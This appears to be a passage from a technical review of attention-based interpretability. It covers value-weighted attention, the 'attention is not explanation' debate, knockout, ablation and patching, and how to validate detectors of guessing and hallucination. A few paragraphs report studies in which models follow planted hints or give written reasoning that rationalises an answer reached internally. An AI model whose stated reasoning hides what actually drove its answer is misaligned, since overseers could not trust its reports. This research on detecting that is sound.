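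| Token | Weight | $f(x)$ | Length of $f(x)$ | Contribution | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | 0.75 | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.4 | (0.18, 0.24) | 0.3 |
| melts | 0.25 | (3.2, −2.4) | 4 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 |

"Ice" has three times the weight of "melts" but contributes less than a third as much.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of a token's contribution, $\lVert\alpha f(x)\rVert$, instead of its weight $\alpha$ alone (value-weighted attention). They applied this measure to BERT on the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used. The heavily attended separators had short vectors $f(x)$, and the more weight a separator received, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). Their contributions were therefore generally small, which supports the suggestion by Clark and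 colleagues that a head attends to a separator when its usual function does not apply. Common words also contributed less because their vectors were shorter. Vector length increased with word rarity (a correlation of 0.75), while the weights hardly varied with frequency (0.06).

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the measure on word alignment. They trained a transformer to translate German into English and used its attention to match each English word to a German one. In the best layer, the error rate against reference alignments was 29.8% with plain attention weights and 25.0% with value-weighted attention.

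The length of a contribution leaves out its direction. Contributions of (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6) both have length 1 but sum to zero. Another head or a later layer can cancel a contribution in the same way. Value-weighted attention therefore measures how much a token adds to a head's output, which may differ from its effect on the answer.

### Tokens that carry information from other tokens

After the first layer, a token's hidden state contains information from earlier tokens, so attention to a word may have little to do with that word. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents Anthropic's tool for examining attention heads, traces such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a text about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") put 0.87 of its attention in one head on the "a" in "a real laugh".

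An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and added features for Zambia to the hidden state of "a". The later head was apparently responding to the mismatch between the two countries. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell to 0.08. The later head's original attention to "a" would look like noise on an attention map.

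### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were already arguing in 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly tested classifiers built on a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions. A single attention layer then averages the hidden states of the words, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, finding diagnoses in hospital records and answering questions.

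They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which estimates how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word, and the change in output when the word is left out. The average rank correlation with the gradient was only 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the task and class. They then shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and in many cases the output barely changed, even if one word had originally received most of the attention.

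Finally, Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed a classifier's output by at most 0.01, and they often found some. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. They concluded that highlighting the attended words as the reason for a prediction is misleading.

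Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, made two objections. The model computes its weights with components trained together with the rest, so weights inserted by hand for one text at a time don't show that any trained model would attend that way. And the existence of another explanation doesn't make the original one false. They ran four tests of their own on LSTM classifiers:

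- **Even weights.** They trained models with the attention fixed to be even. On two sets of news texts, the F1 score fell by less than 0.01, so these models hardly needed attention and say little about whether it explains anything. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Random starts.** They trained eight models from different random starting points, to measure how much attention varies anyway. For records without diabetes, it varied so much that the alternative weights found by Jain and Wallace looked less remarkable.
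- **A trained adversary.** They trained a complete model to match the original's predictions while attending differently. On the IMDb film reviews, it reached an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with clearly different attention. But its attention couldn't move as far from the original as the weights Jain and Wallace had fitted to individual texts.
- **Borrowed weights.** They gave fixed attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. The table shows its F1 scores with weights from different sources.

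| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST (film review sentences) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's attention weights evidently pick out words that are useful for the task. But the simpler network does the classifying in this test, so the result doesn't show that the LSTM itself relied on those words.

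The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that alternative attention patterns exist for some tasks, and they advised caution to anyone looking for a single true explanation of a prediction. They distinguished plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which describe what the model actually did. The claim that attention maps show reasoning requires the maps to be faithful explanations.

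Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attended items instead of rearranging the weights. In classifiers that attended to whole sentences, they compared removing the highest-weighted sentence with removing a random one. For 84% to 90% of the texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. They suggest that several sentences often point to the same answer, in which case a model can use a sentence and still reach the same answer without it.

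### What carries over to current models

The 2019 figures don't transfer directly to current language models. Those classifiers had one or two attention layers, and the experimenters changed only the last one, so new weights affected only the average that the final layer received. In a current model, changing the attention in one layer also changes the hidden states from which later layers compute their own attention. Many of the 2019 tasks also had only two possible outputs, which makes it easier to find other weights with the same result than in a language model, which chooses among thousands of tokens.

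Different attention maps can also have the same effect in a language model. Suppose a token attends to 500 tokens and the value vectors have 64 components. Keeping the head's output unchanged imposes 64 conditions on the weights, and keeping their sum at 1 imposes another. This leaves at least 435 independent ways to shift the weights slightly. Such shifts change the map and can change its entropy or Fiedler value, but the answer stays the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection still applies, because the model's own queries and keys may never produce those other weights.

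Attention weights are also hard to interpret when each hidden state mixes information from several words. When Jain and Wallace used a simple network that keeps words separate until the attention layer, the correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspected that the LSTM's mixing of words had weakened the correlation. Transformers mix tokens in every layer, so the weights of later layers are probably no easier to interpret.

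The low correlations are weaker evidence, because Jain and Wallace didn't treat gradients as the true measure of importance, and *Order in the Court* (2021) says that explanation methods in general tend to disagree.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found that a language model told not to use a certain word gave nearly the same average attention to that word and to "Do not" in the instruction whether it obeyed or disobeyed. Among cases where the model was strongly inclined to use the word, the word's mention in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model disobeyed and 0.012 when it obeyed. "Do not" received 0.006 either way. These are averages over heads and layers, so individual heads could still differ between the two outcomes.

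### Knockout, ablation and patching

Interventions such as attention knockout test influence directly. Knockout removes chosen links by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, just as the causal mask does for later tokens. Removing the link from "spring" to "Ice" changes the row for "spring" from 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The remaining weights grow by a factor of 2.5, so a change in the answer could come from the missing link or from the stronger ones.

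Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used knockout to study how models complete factual statements. In "The capital of France is", for example, they would block the last token from attending to the subject, "France". They blocked these links in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, a larger open model. Blocking them in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60%. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) found that blocking links to the subject and to the words for the relation (such as "capital") did the most damage in layers 10 to 20, for both English and non-English prompts.

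These results show that the last token gets information it needs through attention, but not how the model uses that information. A model that simply named the best-known French city would depend on the same link to "France". *Thought Anchors* applies the same idea to whole sentences by masking them, and it has the same limit.

Head ablation removes a head's entire output, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over many texts. This removes the attention pattern and the values together, so it tests the head as a whole. A small effect is hard to interpret. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) points out that two heads may do the same job, so that removing either one changes little, and that later components may compensate for the loss. A large effect may partly come from giving later layers an input unlike any that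 occurred in training. Using the average instead of zero reduces this problem.

Activation patching avoids some of these difficulties by copying an internal value from one run of the model into another. Suppose we run the model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", then copy one head's output from the French run into the Italian one. We measure the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". If it is 5 in the French run, −3 in the Italian run and 1 after patching, the head has restored

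$$\frac{1-(-3)}{5-(-3)}=0.5$$

or half of the difference. This indicates that the head's output carries information about the country, because the answer moved towards a specific alternative instead of merely getting worse. If the prompts have the same number of tokens, experimenters can also copy only the attention weights and leave the values alone. That tests the attention pattern itself.

| Method | What changes | What an effect on the answer shows | What remains open |
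|---|---|---|---|
| Attention knockout | Chosen links | The answer depends on information passing through these links | How the model uses the information |
| Head ablation | A head's whole output | The answer depends on the head | Whether the effect is specific to the task |
| Activation patching | An internal value, replaced by one from another run | The value carries information that distinguishes the two prompts | How the model computed the value |

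All three describe only the model tested. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that, in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs to recalling a fact at the last token of its subject. Where recall happens can depend on the model's design, so a finding about GPT-2 needs to be tested separately in a newer model.

### An audit of head ablation

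Even a simple ablation can go wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined ablation in GPT-2 small using a copying task. The model read four words, a full stop, then the first three words again, and had to predict the fourth.

Huang found the first problem in an existing piece of code. GPT-2 mixes the outputs of all heads in a layer with one output matrix. To remove a head, the code set a section of the result to zero after this mixing. Suppose two heads produce the numbers $a$ and $b$, and the matrix turns them into $a+b$ and $a-b$. Deleting the first result leaves $a-b$, which still depends on both heads. To remove the first head, we have to set $a$ to zero before the mixing.

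Huang ranked the 144 heads by how much removing each one hurt the model, once with each method. The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and the two top-five lists shared no heads. A published list of important heads could be meaningless if the code behind it contains this error.

Measuring accuracy can also hide the effect of removing a head. GPT-2 small got 0% of a set of additions right, so its accuracy couldn't fall any further. On the copying task it got 99.5% right, but the probability of the correct word can fall considerably before another word becomes more likely. Huang therefore used the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, which can change even when accuracy stays the same.

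To check whether the selected heads mattered more than others, Huang chose the five most important heads on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which multiplies the probability by about 0.66. The average drop was 0.029 for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets of five heads had as large an effect as the selected five.

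The five heads were not clearly specific to copying. By Huang's figures, removing them lowered the log-probability on additions by about 0.27, roughly two thirds of the effect on copying. The difference between the tasks was not significant (p = 0.078) and was smaller in a repeat with 500 examples per task (p = 0.274). Three of the five are in the first layer, which is too early for an induction head. These three may supply information to induction heads in later layers or do something more general.

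The two methods also gave unrelated rankings in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, but the selected heads did affect copying more than addition (p = 0.001). Huang tested no other kind of model and intervened only by setting outputs to zero. The controls are still a useful standard for larger studies.

### What a head does outside the test

A head can pass these controls and still have a misleading label, because a narrow task shows only part of what the head does. Luger and colleagues examined heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku across a broad range of text, including one that earlier research had identified as helping to measure line length. This head attends from one line break to the previous one, but it also connects the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the parts of years, such as "1" and "776". If removing it harmed the model's answers to history questions, the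 cause might be its handling of years rather than any part of the reasoning.

Another head was known for selecting the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most strongly contained such a question. It seems to find and copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, although the researchers aren't fully convinced that this is a single behaviour.

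The researchers tested the head that attended from "Ivory" to "a" on 185 sentences, each claiming that five cities were in the same country when one of them was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. This result suggests that the head detects factual errors, but its behaviour in ordinary text was much less consistent, and some of the examples there weren't about places at all.

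Several heads may also share one function. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for an attention layer, built from simple units that can each draw on several heads. When they restricted each unit to one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active units to be equally accurate. They describe the work as preliminary and regard explaining why models attend where they do as the main unsolved problem.

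### Detecting errors and showing reasoning

An attention map can still help detect errors despite these difficulties. Suppose that uncertainty makes a model attend more to a sink with a value vector near zero, and also makes a wrong answer more likely. Attention on the sink will then predict errors, although the sink adds almost nothing to the answer. A detector like SinkProbe could work well for this reason. It should be judged by how much it improves error prediction on new answers and new datasets over length, format and wording alone. An intervention on the attention that left the answers unchanged would not count against it.

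A causal link can also be useless for detecting wrong answers. A model may depend on the link from "is" to "France" whether it answers "Paris" or "Lyon", so the link would be equally strong in right and wrong answers.

An attention pattern shows reasoning only if the attended tokens affect the answer in a way that matches the steps of the solution. In the egg problem, the model writes 3 × 12 = 36 and then subtracts 4 to get 32. With 5 boxes, it would write 60 and answer 56. Suppose we let the 3-box run write "36" but replace the value vectors at that position with those for "60" from the 5-box run. If the model now answers 56, it has subtracted 4 from the number its attention heads brought forward, which is strong evidence that it computed the last step. Any other wrong answer might only mean that the replacement disrupted the model's processing. If it still answers 32, it may have guessed,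 or it may have obtained the 36 another way, such as by recalculating it from the question.

That experiment tests what the heads read. Testing whether the shape of the attention map matters requires another comparison. Experimenters could lower the Fiedler value by moving attention among irrelevant words while keeping the link to "36", and separately remove that link while keeping the Fiedler value about the same. If only removing the link makes the answer wrong, the model depends on that link, and the overall shape of the map is at most a sign of it.

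## What an experiment must do to validate the claim

Suppose researchers want to test whether the Fiedler value of a model's attention maps is higher when the model reasons than when it guesses. Before comparing maps, they must know which answers came from reasoning and which from guessing. They can't determine this from whether an answer is correct or from the model's written working. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) argues that when a model decides whether to use a tool, its visible reasoning may justify a decision it has already encoded internally. The model must also generate the answers itself, because forced scoring shows only how it processes answers it is given, as Dahlem and colleagues acknowledge.

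### Removing a needed fact

An experiment can make a model guess by removing a fact that the answer depends on. For example, the model could be given this problem: "Sam has 3 full crates of bolts. Each crate holds 14 bolts. Sam loses 4 bolts. How many are left?" The options are 35, 38, 41 and 44, and the model replies with a single letter, so the answers can't differ in length. The right answer is 38. A second version replaces "14" with "some". The four options fit crates of 13, 14, 15 and 16 bolts, so the prompt no longer favours any of them.

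After the model has answered the second version, the group draws the crate size at random from these four. About a quarter of the guesses are then right. As in *Why Didn't It Check?*, no feature of the attention maps can distinguish the right guesses from the wrong ones, so an analysis that keeps finding a difference is faulty.

This label can be wrong in both directions. A model that lacks a fact may assume one and reason from it. With boxes of eggs, for example, it might assume a dozen per box, compute 3 × 12 − 4 = 32 and choose the nearest option. This is less likely with crates of bolts, which have no usual size. A model that has all the facts may still guess. To check for this, the group can change 14 to 13, 15 and 16 and keep only the problems where the model answers all four versions correctly. A model that picks at random would do so in only one problem out of 256.

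The two versions also differ in wording, so a measure based on attention maps might respond to the number itself, or to a sign that the model has recognised an unanswerable question. The experiment therefore needs a second source of labels, and the measure should work with both.

### Planting a hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, asked three open models multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once for each option with a hint favouring it. The hint was an expert's suggestion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag in the prompt. They call an answer motivated if the model switches to the hinted option, and aligned if it chooses that option with or without the hint. Both groups of answers follow the same kinds of hint, so the wording of the prompt is little help in telling them apart.

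The labels "motivated" and "aligned" can correlate strongly with correctness, even though their definitions don't mention it. Suppose a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly without a hint, and switches equally often whichever other option the hint favours. Then 80% of the aligned answers are right, but only about 7% of the motivated ones (0.2 × 1/3), because a motivated answer can be right only if the model was wrong at first and the hint favoured the right option. A detector that detected only whether an answer was correct would separate motivated from aligned answers with an AUROC of 0.87. The experiment should therefore compare motivated and aligned answers separately among right answers and among wrong ones.

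A switch in the model's answer shows that the answer depends on the hint, which isn't quite the same as guessing. The model may have worked backwards from the hint, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with the cosine problem. An answer that doesn't change may also be a guess that came out the same way twice.

Finding a trace of the hint inside a model doesn't show that the model used it. Mirtaheri and Belkin recovered the hinted option from the final hidden states of two of their models with over 86% accuracy, and accuracy remained high even when the model hadn't followed the hint.

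### Checking an intermediate result

Neither method produces many errors reached by reasoning, but questions that link two facts can. If a model wrongly places Dallas in Oklahoma and therefore names Oklahoma City as the capital of the state containing Dallas, it has reached a wrong answer by reasoning. The group can replace the model's representation of the state with one from another prompt, as Lindsey and colleagues did. If the answer changes to the capital of the new state, the original answer, right or wrong, depended on the intermediate fact.

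If the answer stays the same, the result is ambiguous, because the group may have changed the wrong layer or the model may have a second way of reaching the answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of statistical practice in research on model internals, calls the second case overdetermination. The group should leave unchanged answers unlabelled and report how many there were, because excluding difficult cases can make a detector look better than it is.

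Position can bias labels of this kind. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) labels hidden states from a chain of thought by whether patching with them succeeds. Patching succeeded more often with states from earlier positions, so a classifier could score well by recognising position alone. As a control, the experimenters shuffled the labels among states at the same position and retrained the classifiers. The original classifiers did better in all 50 of the main comparisons, so position alone can't explain their success. Their average AUROC advantage was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

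### Comparing the map with simpler signals

With 500 reasoned and 500 guessed answers, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.018, small enough to distinguish 0.55 from chance. The experiment must then test whether something simpler than the attention map separates the two groups equally well.

If the answers vary in length or format, the experiment has to compare answers that are matched on both. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), one model's hallucination rate rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth of responses to 0.85 in the longest. Within each fifth, length predicted hallucinations only slightly better than chance, with average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.57, so dividing the responses into five groups by length removed most of the effect of length, but not quite all.

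A text-only classifier measures how well wording alone predicts whether an answer is supported. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) gave a simple word-frequency classifier only the answers from HaluBench, a hallucination benchmark. It detected answers unsupported by the source texts with an AUROC of 0.84. They filtered the benchmark before testing their own detectors on it.

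The text classifier must also be strong. For a given model, the text determines the attention map, so beating a word counter only shows that the map contains more than word frequencies. Internal signals can beat more capable text-based methods. Mirtaheri and Belkin's classifiers, applied to hidden states after the model had finished its working, detected motivated answers better than GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model with access to the full working. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* that a model's activations contain more information than its tokens about which steps matter. Neither result shows that attention maps have the same advantage.

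The probability that the model gave to its own tokens is another baseline that takes little compute. Noël tested it on proofs by Llama-3.1-8B, where it separated valid from invalid proofs slightly better than HFER did (AUROC 0.979 against 0.962). Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.988. When each measure was used to pick one proof out of 16 attempts, HFER picked a valid one for 34.2% of the problems and token probability for 29.8%. HFER seems to add something, but its AUROC of 0.962 looks much less impressive given that the baseline scored higher.

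An experiment should test whether attention maps add useful information to hidden states. Volodichev and colleagues tested attention features together with hidden states and output probabilities, using four Qwen3 models and three benchmarks. Adding attention significantly improved detection in 6 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, after a correction for multiple tests, and never significantly worsened it. This is good evidence that attention statistics can add information. But the labels recorded whether the supplied text supported the answer, so the test doesn't show whether attention helps detect guessing.

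### Shuffled labels and random weights

A flexible classifier can learn almost any labels, including meaningless ones. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained classifiers, known as probes, to identify a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, which gave every distinct word a random tag that a probe could learn only by memorising words. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus the accuracy on the control task.

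| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network's accuracy is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

To test a detector based on attention maps, researchers can shuffle the "reasoned" and "guessed" labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. They should shuffle labels only among answers of similar length and format, because shuffling across all answers would also break any link between label and length, and a detector that relied on length alone would then pass the test.

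*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because the best model for a random-tag task only memorises, which makes the task unlike natural language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe learned random tags with 74.48% accuracy. That score would make it the least selective probe tested, but the study's other results indicated the opposite. A low score on shuffled labels rules out some procedural errors, but it can't establish what the real labels measure.

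Another control uses a model with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed it for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter to a model's output. The experimenters replaced the learned weights with random ones, throughout the model or one layer at a time. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the model has learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task and the data, so the group should run this test on its own problems.

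An experiment would need to pass the trained model's prompts and answers through copies of the model with random weights and apply the same detector to their attention maps. A random copy can't reason, but its maps still depend on the causal mask and on the length and wording of the text. For example, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes on every layer of BERT distinguished positive from negative film reviews better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

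With $B$ random copies, the p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of copies that score at least as high as the trained model}}{B+1}$$

The lowest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100. Noël's "random baseline" consists of coin flips and always answering "invalid", so it doesn't test whether the spectral signature depends on learned weights.

### Fixing the measure before the test

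The dead salmon in the title comes from a 2009 experiment. Researchers put the fish in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to social situations. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

When many attention measures are tested, it is easy to mistake a chance result for a real one. Testing 5 measures on every head of a model with 32 layers of 32 heads takes 32 × 32 × 5 = 5,120 tests. If none of the measures is related to guessing, about 51 will pass p = 0.01 by chance. With 50 reasoned and 50 guessed answers and independent tests, the largest Cohen's d would typically be about 0.8 by chance alone, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71.

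In real models the tests aren't independent, because neighbouring layers often produce similar values. The expected number of false positives is still 51, but they tend to cluster, which can look like a consistent pattern across layers.

The simplest correction divides the required p-value by the number of tests, which gives about 0.000002. Reaching that value would take about 512,000 random-weight copies. If the group chooses one measure in advance, 99 copies are enough. Such corrections don't help against confounds, because confounds produce real differences.

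The group should choose the measure, layer, sign and threshold on one set of problems and record them before testing new tasks and new models. Heads and layers don't correspond exactly between models, so the group needs a rule that applies to any model, such as averaging all heads in the layer closest to 90% of the depth. It should first test the original threshold unchanged. Since Noël's thresholds didn't carry over between models, it can also set a new one as a second test, using labelled answers that it leaves out of the scoring. The sign has to stay the same in both tests. If the Fiedler value is higher for reasoning in one model and lower in another, the original hypothesis is wrong, even if a retrained classifier can use both patterns.

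Doubtful labels, such as those on Noël's relabelled proofs, need judges who haven't seen the map scores. Two raters audited 51 of those proofs and classed 13.7% as incomplete attempts in which the model admitted failure.

### How many alarms would be right

A detector that passes these tests may still be of limited use when errors are rare. Suppose that 5% of answers are wrong, and the detector catches 90% of wrong answers and clears 90% of right ones. Out of 1,000 answers:

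| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Right answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, about 32%, are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 90% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A balanced test set can therefore overstate how reliable a detector's alarms will be in use.

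Most of the published detectors are also less accurate than this example. If the scores for correct and incorrect answers follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of errors while passing 90% of correct answers requires an AUROC of about 0.965. LapEigvals averaged 0.82, which corresponds to about 74% for each. If 5% of answers were wrong, about 13% of the answers it flagged would be errors. The same calculation applies to guesses, but for a real system it requires knowing how often the model guesses.

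### Which models the test can reach

Most of the attention-map studies used models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters, and the largest model in the detector tests was Qwen3-32B. It is still unknown whether the same measures work in much larger models. When a company keeps a model's weights closed, outside researchers can't examine the model's attention.

Volodichev and colleagues get around this by running a closed model's prompt and answer through a small open model. Used as a detector with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this method beat the best of nine language-model judges on two of three benchmarks. But this is forced scoring, so the open model's attention maps don't show how the closed model produced the answer. Only the developer, or someone with the developer's permission, could test the stronger versions of the claim on a closed model.

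Even with open weights, the attention matrix may never exist in full. FlashAttention, a widely used fast method, computes attention in small blocks and doesn't store the weights. Storing them for one layer with 32 heads takes about a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens and tens of gigabytes at 16,000 to 32,000. Volodichev and colleagues sorted attention statistics by what it takes to compute them without the matrix:

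| What the computation needs | Examples |
|---|---|
| Running totals during the normal computation | Entropy of a row, lookback ratio |
| A few extra weights per row | LLM-Check's self-attention score, RAUQ |
| A second pass over all the weights | SinkProbe's sink scores |
| The full matrix | TOHA's topological divergence |

Computing the statistics behind five published detectors added 16% to Qwen3-8B's processing time at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000. The same approach should work for LapEigvals, which needs only the attention matrix's column totals and each token's attention to itself.

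Noël's measures take more computation because they require the eigenvalues or eigenvectors of a large matrix. He cut the time for a 10,000-token text from 47.3 seconds to 0.8 by computing only 50 extreme eigenvalues. But HFER with its default cut-off depends on half of the eigenvectors, so 50 eigenvalues aren't enough to calculate it.

Some newer designs change what the attention map means. With sparse attention, each token can attend to only some of the earlier tokens, so a missing link may reflect the design rather than the content. Linear attention replaces the softmax with a running summary of the text and never computes separate weights for pairs of tokens. Researchers can work out equivalent weights, but in some designs these can be negative or fail to sum to 1. The Laplacian sum can then be negative, and the Fiedler value loses its usual meaning. A measure that works with ordinary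 attention would need a new definition and a new test for such models.

### Results that would decide between the claims

The three versions of the claim can succeed or fail separately. A null result is informative only if the study was large enough to give a narrow confidence interval. An AUROC of 0.52 with a confidence interval from 0.48 to 0.56 is good evidence against a strong signal, but an interval from 0.35 to 0.69 does not rule one out.

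| Version of the claim | Results that would support it | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A map feature correlates with correctness | With layer, sign and threshold fixed in advance, the feature predicts errors on new tasks and models, and it improves a classifier that already uses length, wording and token probability | The feature fails on new tasks, adds nothing among answers of similar length and format, or works equally well in copies with random weights |
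| The map shows whether the model reasoned or guessed | The feature separates reasoned from guessed answers among right answers and also among wrong ones, with the same sign for every labelling method | Lucky guesses score like correct reasoning and reasoned errors like unlucky guesses, or the feature works with only one labelling method |
| The pattern is part of what makes the answer right | Disturbing the pattern makes reasoned answers wrong in the way the solution's steps predict, restoring it brings the right answers back, and equally large changes elsewhere do much less damage | The answers stay right without the pattern, or equally large changes to unrelated attention do just as much damage |
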